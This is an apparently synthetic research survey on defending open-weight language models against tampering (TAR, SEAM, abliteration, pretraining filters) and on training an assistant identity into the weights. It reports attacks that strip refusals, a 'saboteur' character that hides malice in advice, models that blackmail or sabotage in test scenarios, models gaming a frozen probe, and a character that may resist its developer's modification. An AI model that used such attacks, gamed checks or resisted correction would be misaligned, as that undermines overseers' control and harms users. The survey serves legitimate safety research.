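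In tests on Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. Strong attacks sharply reduced the model's general ability, as intended. In one experiment, the harmful training data came from categories of harm that were not used in SEAM's training. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 77.5% and left its general ability almost intact, at 48.9%. The same attack left the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of zero and a general ability of 26.6%, and its answers were no longer informative.

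The weakest attack in the same experiment did slightly better. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. This attack narrowly met that definition, with scores of 11.7% and 49.7%, though the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1%. Self-destruction only hinders an attacker who fine-tunes too aggressively, and an attacker who ruins one copy can try again with the original file.

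Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to SEAM. The most natural response to this kind of defence is to pursue a harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's abilities, but they leave such attacks for future work.

### How TamperBench ranks the defences

Each defence originally came with its own tests, which made comparisons unreliable. The TamperBench test suite applies the same tests to all of them. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models and searched for the most effective settings for each combination. They counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Without this rule, an attack could appear to succeed even if it left the model too damaged to give useful answers to the requests it no longer refused.

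Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under its most damaging attack. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. Under one attack, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

Among five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by the defences' developers, TAR reduced the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. However, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. The 10% rule measures damage from each model's own starting point, so an attacker who defeats TAR is left with a much less capable model than one who attacks the original.

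The researchers then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models:

| Defence | Harmfulness after malicious attacks | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | At least 0.70 on average | MMLU-Pro on the Llama models falls from 38–46% to 7–9% |
| TAR | Falls from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with no effect on the other two models | Large loss in the version its developers released |
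| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | Varies |

No defence in the table both resists the attack strongly and keeps the model useful. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned defence had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Under a much weaker version, with little training and very little harmful data, a carefully tuned version of Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be worthwhile for a developer worried about customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

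TamperBench doesn't include SEAM. The most similar method in the table is SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this behavior will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Why protection erodes as training continues

A defender has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then decide how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this asymmetry explains many of the failures. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each builds in a limited picture of the attacker, in one of four ways:

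- **A safe neighbourhood.** The developer trains the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change by up to a certain amount.
- **Scrambled representations.** The developer makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise, so that fine-tuning has little to build on.
- **A simulated attack.** The developer penalises bad outcomes after a short imagined attack, as in TAR.
- **A coupling.** The developer ties progress on harmful tasks to losses on ordinary ones, as in SEAM.

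The safe neighbourhood shows the problem most simply. The developer minimises

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ),

which is the worst error on safe, useful behaviour for any change δ in a permitted set Δ. Suppose Δ contains every change of length 1 or less, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in a consistent direction. After 100 steps the weights reach the edge of the protected region, and the training has promised nothing about what lies beyond it. TAR and SEAM have less definite boundaries, but the same argument applies. TAR prepares the model for attacks like the simulated ones, and SEAM shapes the gradients around the released weights. Once fine-tuning has moved the weights far enough, nothing forces the two gradients to remain opposed.

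To test this, the researchers applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three intensities. They varied only the length of the attack, and recorded harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In the most intense attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

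Some attacks made a defended model more harmful without reducing its general ability. An attack on a version of Llama 2 defended with a method called Vaccine raised its harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability from 45.1% to 53.7%. Models trained to self-destruct often did so only partially. CTRAP trains a model to collapse after harmful fine-tuning, but the general ability of a Zephyr model trained this way fell only about seven percentage points (from 57.4% to 50.1%) as its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

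In the one combination that held, a defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with a general ability of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. The results show that surviving a fixed amount of training is weak evidence that a defence will survive more. However, Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and didn't test TAR or SEAM, so their results don't show how quickly either would fail.

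### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist an attacker who trains the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested attacks that involve no training. The more effective one was abliteration, which removes a refusal direction from the weights. The researchers applied both defences to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after abliteration.

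| Test set | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM fails against abliteration because its trap works only when an attacker follows the harmful gradient, which abliteration doesn't use. The edited SEAM model kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 61.5% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 63.0% before the edit. The attacker therefore gets a capable, compliant model, which SEAM was designed to prevent.

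TAR was clearly harder to abliterate than SEAM in these experiments, but it's unclear by how much. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any of many variants of the edit produced a harmful answer. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. But a second set of results in the same paper gives TAR rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what appears to be the same test.

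TAR also sharply lowered the model's MMLU score, from 68.0% without a defence to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. The share of harmless instructions the model refused rose slightly under both defences, from 0.1% to 2.6% with SEAM and 2.4% with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues then tried to close the gap with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses TAR's central idea but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Used alone, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%.

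A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compared both kinds of attack on BeaverTails:

| Defence | Success after harmful fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Combining TAR and ART gave the best overall protection, but two-thirds of harmful requests still succeeded after abliteration. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and SEAM did almost nothing against abliteration. Each defence helps mainly against the attack its developers designed it to resist. With TAR, 83% of harmful requests succeeded after abliteration here, compared with 26% in the first experiment, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains and tests it.

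Kuo and colleagues draw the lesson that these defences suppress a model's willingness to use harmful knowledge but leave the knowledge in place.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons.

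Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The stricter version removes all of these documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. In the milder version, a small classifier checks the documents flagged in the data for the final phase of training and restores those it classifies as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the model's training compute, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

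The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers put this at more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after pretraining. They also made one of the clearest comparisons between changing a model's activations and changing what it has learned, by testing circuit breaking. This defence trains a model to shift its activations on harmful examples to a right angle from their original direction while keeping its activations on harmless examples the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

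Filtered models still used a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and the two defences worked well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages at the same time.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The public biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity question sets and texts used in this research reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The models in the study were small, had no chat training, and answered questions that are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so it is uncertain how hard a real product would be to attack.

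### A challenge to the filtering result

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argued that missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Their simplest example is a model with two weights, a and b, that answers abx to an input x of 1 or −1. The attacker wants it to answer x. The error is

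½(ab − 1)².

Two models can give identical outputs that contain no information about the right answer, yet differ in how easily they relearn it. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model always outputs 0, but a single training step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes the model perfect. With a = 0 and b = 0, the model also always outputs 0, but it never learns because both gradients are zero.

The researchers then tested O'Brien and colleagues' models. They changed the weights in a way that takes little compute and affects how a model learns but not how it answers, before running a short fine-tuning attack on biosecurity questions.

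| Model | Accuracy on questions used in the attack | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the change, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Although the unfiltered model had all the knowledge that filtering removes, an opposite change made it generalise slightly worse than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can make such changes.

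That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The attack lasted 293 steps, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, and the researchers ran each version only three times. On new questions, the modified filtered model still scored six percentage points below the unfiltered one, though results varied by about that much between runs. Rosati and colleagues do establish the narrower point that, to certify a model as tamper-resistant, a developer has to show both what information is missing and that no easy change would make the model learn faster.

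### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering training data may not protect a model's character, even if it keeps out knowledge as well as O'Brien and colleagues first reported. They noticed that filtering toxic or generally harmful text had worked much less well than filtering biology text. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of these studies, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaviour.

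Their hypothesized explanation is that knowledge and propensities depend on different kinds of data. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents. If those documents are missing, a model can't easily work the fact out, and an attacker has to find someone who knows it. A model can learn a propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, from many kinds of text without precise knowledge, and anyone can write examples of it.

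TAR's original results fit this explanation. The method kept accuracy on biosecurity questions close to guessing after fine-tuning, but lowered the success rate of harmful requests by less than nine percentage points. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because they used different losses and amounts of training.

Identity is a propensity. An attacker who wants a model to call itself a pirate, a human lawyer or a malicious machine needs examples of that character talking, but no secret information. The examples can look harmless, as they did in the dataset based on Hitler's biography. A developer also couldn't filter every alternative to the assistant out of the training data, because other characters appear throughout fiction, history, journalism and ordinary conversation. A model that had never read about them would understand people poorly, and the assistant itself seems to draw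 on helpful human characters from the same data.

A developer could still remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens, from the model. This would limit the harm a malicious persona could do if the model lost its identity, but it would not help preserve that identity.

### Comparison with activation-level safeguards

The table compares these defences with activation capping from the perspective of a developer worried about people who hold the weights. The MMLU figures come from Kuo and colleagues' versions of TAR and SEAM.

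| Safeguard | What it protects | Who must cooperate | What an attack requires | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | The assistant character, along one direction | Whoever runs the model | Leaving out the cap | Almost none on four benchmarks |
| TAR | Refusal, or ignorance of a subject | The developer, before release | Different or longer fine-tuning, or abliteration | Large (MMLU falls from 68.0% to 47.4%) |
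| SEAM | Refusal | The developer, before release | Abliteration, with no training | Moderate (MMLU falls from 68.0% to 63.0%) |
| Pretraining filters | Ignorance of a subject | The developer, before pretraining | Expert data and longer fine-tuning, or the facts in the prompt | None found outside the subject |

The main advantage of the last three is that they don't depend on anyone's cooperation after release. An attacker has to actively remove them, even if that takes as little effort as abliteration. Their disadvantage is that the developer can't update them after release, while a provider can recalibrate a cap or a monitor at any time.

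They also protect different things, so a developer can use them together. A company that hosts a model with filtered knowledge can still cap its activations, and a customer who manages to change the model's character would find less in it that is dangerous to know. SEAM may be more useful to a fine-tuning service than to the developer of an open model, because customers of a hosted model can't abliterate it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on mixtures of harmful and harmless data, SEAM kept the harmfulness score at 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

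### No tamper-resistant identity found

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no attempt to train a model's identity to resist tampering. The defences above protect refusals or restrict knowledge, and their evaluations measure harmful answers or test scores, so a model could pass all of them while claiming to be human.

In principle, a developer could adapt TAR to protect the assistant identity. Training would fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of another character, penalise the copy for abandoning the assistant identity, and adjust the original weights to reduce that penalty. The modest results for refusal are a reason to expect only modest resistance, and the penalty would be hard to choose. If L_TR were computed from the attacked copy's projection onto a fixed Assistant Axis, training could keep the projection high while the character changed, just as models learned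 to satisfy a frozen probe without becoming much safer. A penalty based on what the model says about itself would be harder to satisfy this way, but a character can change a great deal and still introduce itself as an AI.

Adapting SEAM to protect a model's identity would raise a different problem, because SEAM needs a clear separation between harmful training, which should ruin the model, and legitimate training, which should not. Many legitimate users of open models want to change the model's character, for example to create a game villain or a company mascot. A model that stopped working whenever its persona changed would be useless to them. The gradients from training a model to play a villain may also be hard to distinguish from those from training it to be malicious.

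Even harmless fine-tuning disturbs a model's ability to stay in character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measures how consistently a model answers the same question when it plays the same persona several times. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced this consistency by 75% on average, but fine-tuning on secure code also reduced it by 60%. Large changes were much more common after training on insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points between repetitions for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question after training on insecure code, 2 after training on secure code, and none before fine-tuning. A test of tamper-resistant identity would therefore need harmlessly fine-tuned models for comparison, or researchers could mistake ordinary instability for a successful attack.

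## Training the identity itself into the weights

The safeguards described so far protect a character that the model already has. A developer can instead try to train the character so thoroughly that it stays stable without them. The character is then part of the weights, so every downloaded copy has it and users don't need to run extra code, but further training can still change it.

Researchers have trained an identity into a model's weights in two ways. One is to give a finished chat model a new character, and that character mostly held when users told the model to drop it. The other is to build the character in from the start of pretraining. When researchers edited the weights of models trained this way, the models refused far less often but still made better choices in moral dilemmas than ordinary models did. Neither group reports testing its models against adversarial fine-tuning.

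### Two stages of character training

AI companies train the characters of their assistants but don't fully disclose how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the process in *Open Character Training*. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and described each new character in about ten first-person statements.

The first training stage, distillation, uses a larger model as a teacher. The teacher has the statements in its system prompt when it answers a set of prompts, and the model in training answers the same prompts without them. DPO then trains the model to prefer the teacher's answers over its own.

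In the second stage, introspection, the model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a letter to an earlier version or an encyclopedia-style biography, and has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on this text is meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out.

The researchers trained eleven characters. Eight were defined mainly by their manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three were defined by their values. One puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one is a saboteur that hides malice in advice that seems helpful.

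Some of these models changed little in the narrow sense of identity. The sarcastic Llama still called itself a language model. The nonchalant one kept the name Llama but described it as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

### Telling the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the models were only playing a role by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts. Most of the instructions were to stop role-playing or to answer in the model's natural style. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters had written each reply.

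For comparison, they gave untrained models the same character through a system prompt or steering. The system prompts often failed, and the models reverted to the generic assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained with distillation alone.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in the usual assistant voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the character in that second reply (1 is perfect). The other rows show how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's replies as more coherent than the alternative.

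| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The coherence figures may overstate how well the method performed, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher model. The steering also imposed a new character at every token, so the comparison provides little evidence about activation capping.

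Developers don't always want a character that ignores these instructions. One of the eight instructions was to use the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which is a reasonable request from a user.

### What the new characters replaced

These tests changed only the prompts. Nobody fine-tuned the trained models again, so the tests don't directly measure whether their characters would survive an attacker who has the weights.

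The study contains some discouraging indirect evidence. All three models already had a default character from their developers, yet a LoRA add-on trained on roughly 14 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, gave each model eleven different characters.

Little of the models' original characters seems to have survived. The researchers ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character.

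The saboteur was trained by the same process as the others. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it asked leading questions about whether the marriage was worth continuing, whereas GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code had suggested a hitman in reply to the same prompt. Thorough character training therefore benefits whoever trains the model last, and with open weights that may not be the developer.

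### Reflections from the start of pretraining

A character learned earlier might be harder to replace. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Adding more text about well-behaved AI systems made the models better aligned, and the improvement persisted through post-training.

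Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and added comments in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining data. They started with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and privacy. Another model read part of a document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, called a reflection, based on these articles. The researchers inserted reflections into about 10% of all documents, and half of these documents were harmful and half benign. Each reflection came right after the marker that would later open the assistant's turns in a chat.

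The model thus learns what people write from the document, and learns from the reflection how the assistant would judge that writing. The reflections average 53 tokens and add only about 0.55% to the training data.

Post-training then has to attach the assistant to this persona, a step the researchers call persona binding. For this, they used 300,000 conversations whose answers follow the same constitution and often cite its articles.

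They compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and post-trained identically:

- an ordinary model
- one that learned nothing from the harmful documents
- one with reflections throughout pretraining
- one with reflections only in the final phase of pretraining
- one with reflections in both

On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, where guessing gives 25%, the model with reflections throughout scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%. The model with reflections also chose the risky option 18.2 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered. In one of these dilemmas, a user asks the model directly what it is, and hiding that it is an AI counts as deception. Reflections only in the final phase didn't improve the choices in these dilemmas, but they did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

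These scores measure the models' leanings, not how they act. When asked to pick a letter, the small models chose the first one about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore showed each constitution question with its options in four different orders and added up the log-probabilities the model gave each option.

The advantage in the dilemmas was smaller in a smaller model, at only 2.2 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. This is encouraging for larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

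### Does the persona reach the assistant?

To test whether the finished assistant retained anything from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. The ordinary model then never cited it, but the model with reflections still cited articles removed this way at 21% of its usual rate, so it must have learned them in pretraining.

The grammatical person of the reflections also mattered in the smaller model, where third-person reflections left the score on the constitution test close to the ordinary model's. The researchers' earlier forum post, also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, attributes this to the model learning first-person reflections as the speaker's own views.

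Binding is fragile, however. Post-training on the same prompts with ordinary answers removed most of the advantage in the dilemmas. For the model that saw reflections in both phases, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 39% of the time after ordinary post-training and 12% after matching post-training. Someone who downloads the pretrained model and post-trains it on standard data would therefore lose much of the benefit without trying to.

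### Editing the weights and changing the template

Minder and colleagues then separately tested two ways of interfering with the finished models. One was abliteration, the same edit that defeated SEAM. The other was removing the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking.

Both changes are more relevant to open weights than an adversarial prompt is, because anyone running their own copy of the model can make them, while a customer of a hosted model normally can't.

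The paper describes the template test in two ways. According to the appendix, a plain transcript with five sample questions and answers replaced the template. The main text describes a much smaller change, in which the ordinary word "assistant" replaced the special marker.

The table also includes a test of routine fine-tuning on chemistry teaching material. "Values" means performance on the constitution test and the dilemmas.

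| Change to the finished model | Resistance to harmful requests | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Breaks down in all five models | Worsen, but models with reflections from the start stay ahead |
| Template removed | Breaks down in all five models | Hardly change |
| 60,000 chemistry examples | Success rate of undisguised requests rises from about 2% to 20–60% | Worsen, but models with reflections from the start stay ahead |
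| The same, plus 3,000 safety examples | Success rate returns to about 2% | Mostly recover |

Abliterating the model and removing the template changed its general ability by at most three percentage points, so anyone who made these changes would have a working model that seldom refuses.

Minder and colleagues conclude that values sit deeper in the model than refusals. That may be true, but the abliteration test is weak evidence for it, because the edit targets only refusal. A fairer test would remove whatever direction carries the persona, and they haven't reported such a test. The chemistry result is better evidence, because that training didn't target refusal in particular.

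The models trained on reflections also lost the most resistance to jailbreaks under both changes. The researchers suggest that better alignment may give a model a sharper internal representation of harmful behaviour, which is easier to find and remove with an edit. In the forum post, they point out that a well-defined persona is also a good target for monitoring and steering, and they hope to locate it in the activations. A company hosting the model could then monitor that persona more accurately than the usual assistant, but if the weights are public, an attacker could look for it too.

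A deeper character may not be better in every respect. Of the seven kinds of risk in the dilemmas, the ordinary model did best on one, the risk that an AI resists human attempts to modify it. This may be chance, since the categories are fairly small and the researchers trained each model only once. But a character that resists attackers could plausibly resist its developer too.

### How far the training carries over

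If a model shows its trained identity only in situations that resemble the training data, the identity is easy to bypass, even without changing the weights. The best evidence on this from a leading laboratory is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional scenarios where the models acted on their own. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of this behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the training data also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

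A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. This training also did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, so it had probably changed more than the response to one kind of test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs generalised too, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% although the stories weren't about blackmail.

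These gains persisted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic ran that training itself and chose tasks that reward harmlessness, so the reinforcement learning favored the same behavior as the earlier training.

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully attached to the Claude persona. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

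A good result on one kind of test may not hold in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test and brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues note that they tested a limited set of scenarios and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also tried many variants of their datasets, and the first, most obvious attempt barely worked.

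### Training against a trained identity

Neither Maiya and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues report fine-tuning their models on data meant to replace the character. In the forum post, the SPP researchers called further fine-tuning the most obvious stress test for their method and made adversarial fine-tuning a priority. The later paper includes only the chemistry test.

Some evidence suggests that a character learned in pretraining lasts longer than one added afterwards. Minder and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that saw data earlier retained more of what they learned from it through later fine-tuning, and their own models kept their lead after the chemistry training. But that training weakened every model's values. The remedy was to mix in safety examples, which an attacker would not do, though a fine-tuning service could.

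Their released data could be used to build a direct test. About 10% of the reflections mention a fact about the persona, such as its name (Cato in the post-training data) or the laboratory that made it. The researchers planned an evaluation using such facts but dropped it. Someone could now fine-tune the ordinary model and the one trained on reflections on the same examples of another character, and count how many examples each needs before it stops calling itself Cato.

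Even if an attacker needed ten times as many examples, that might not protect an open model for long. Maiya and colleagues generated most of their training data automatically, and an attacker could probably do the same.
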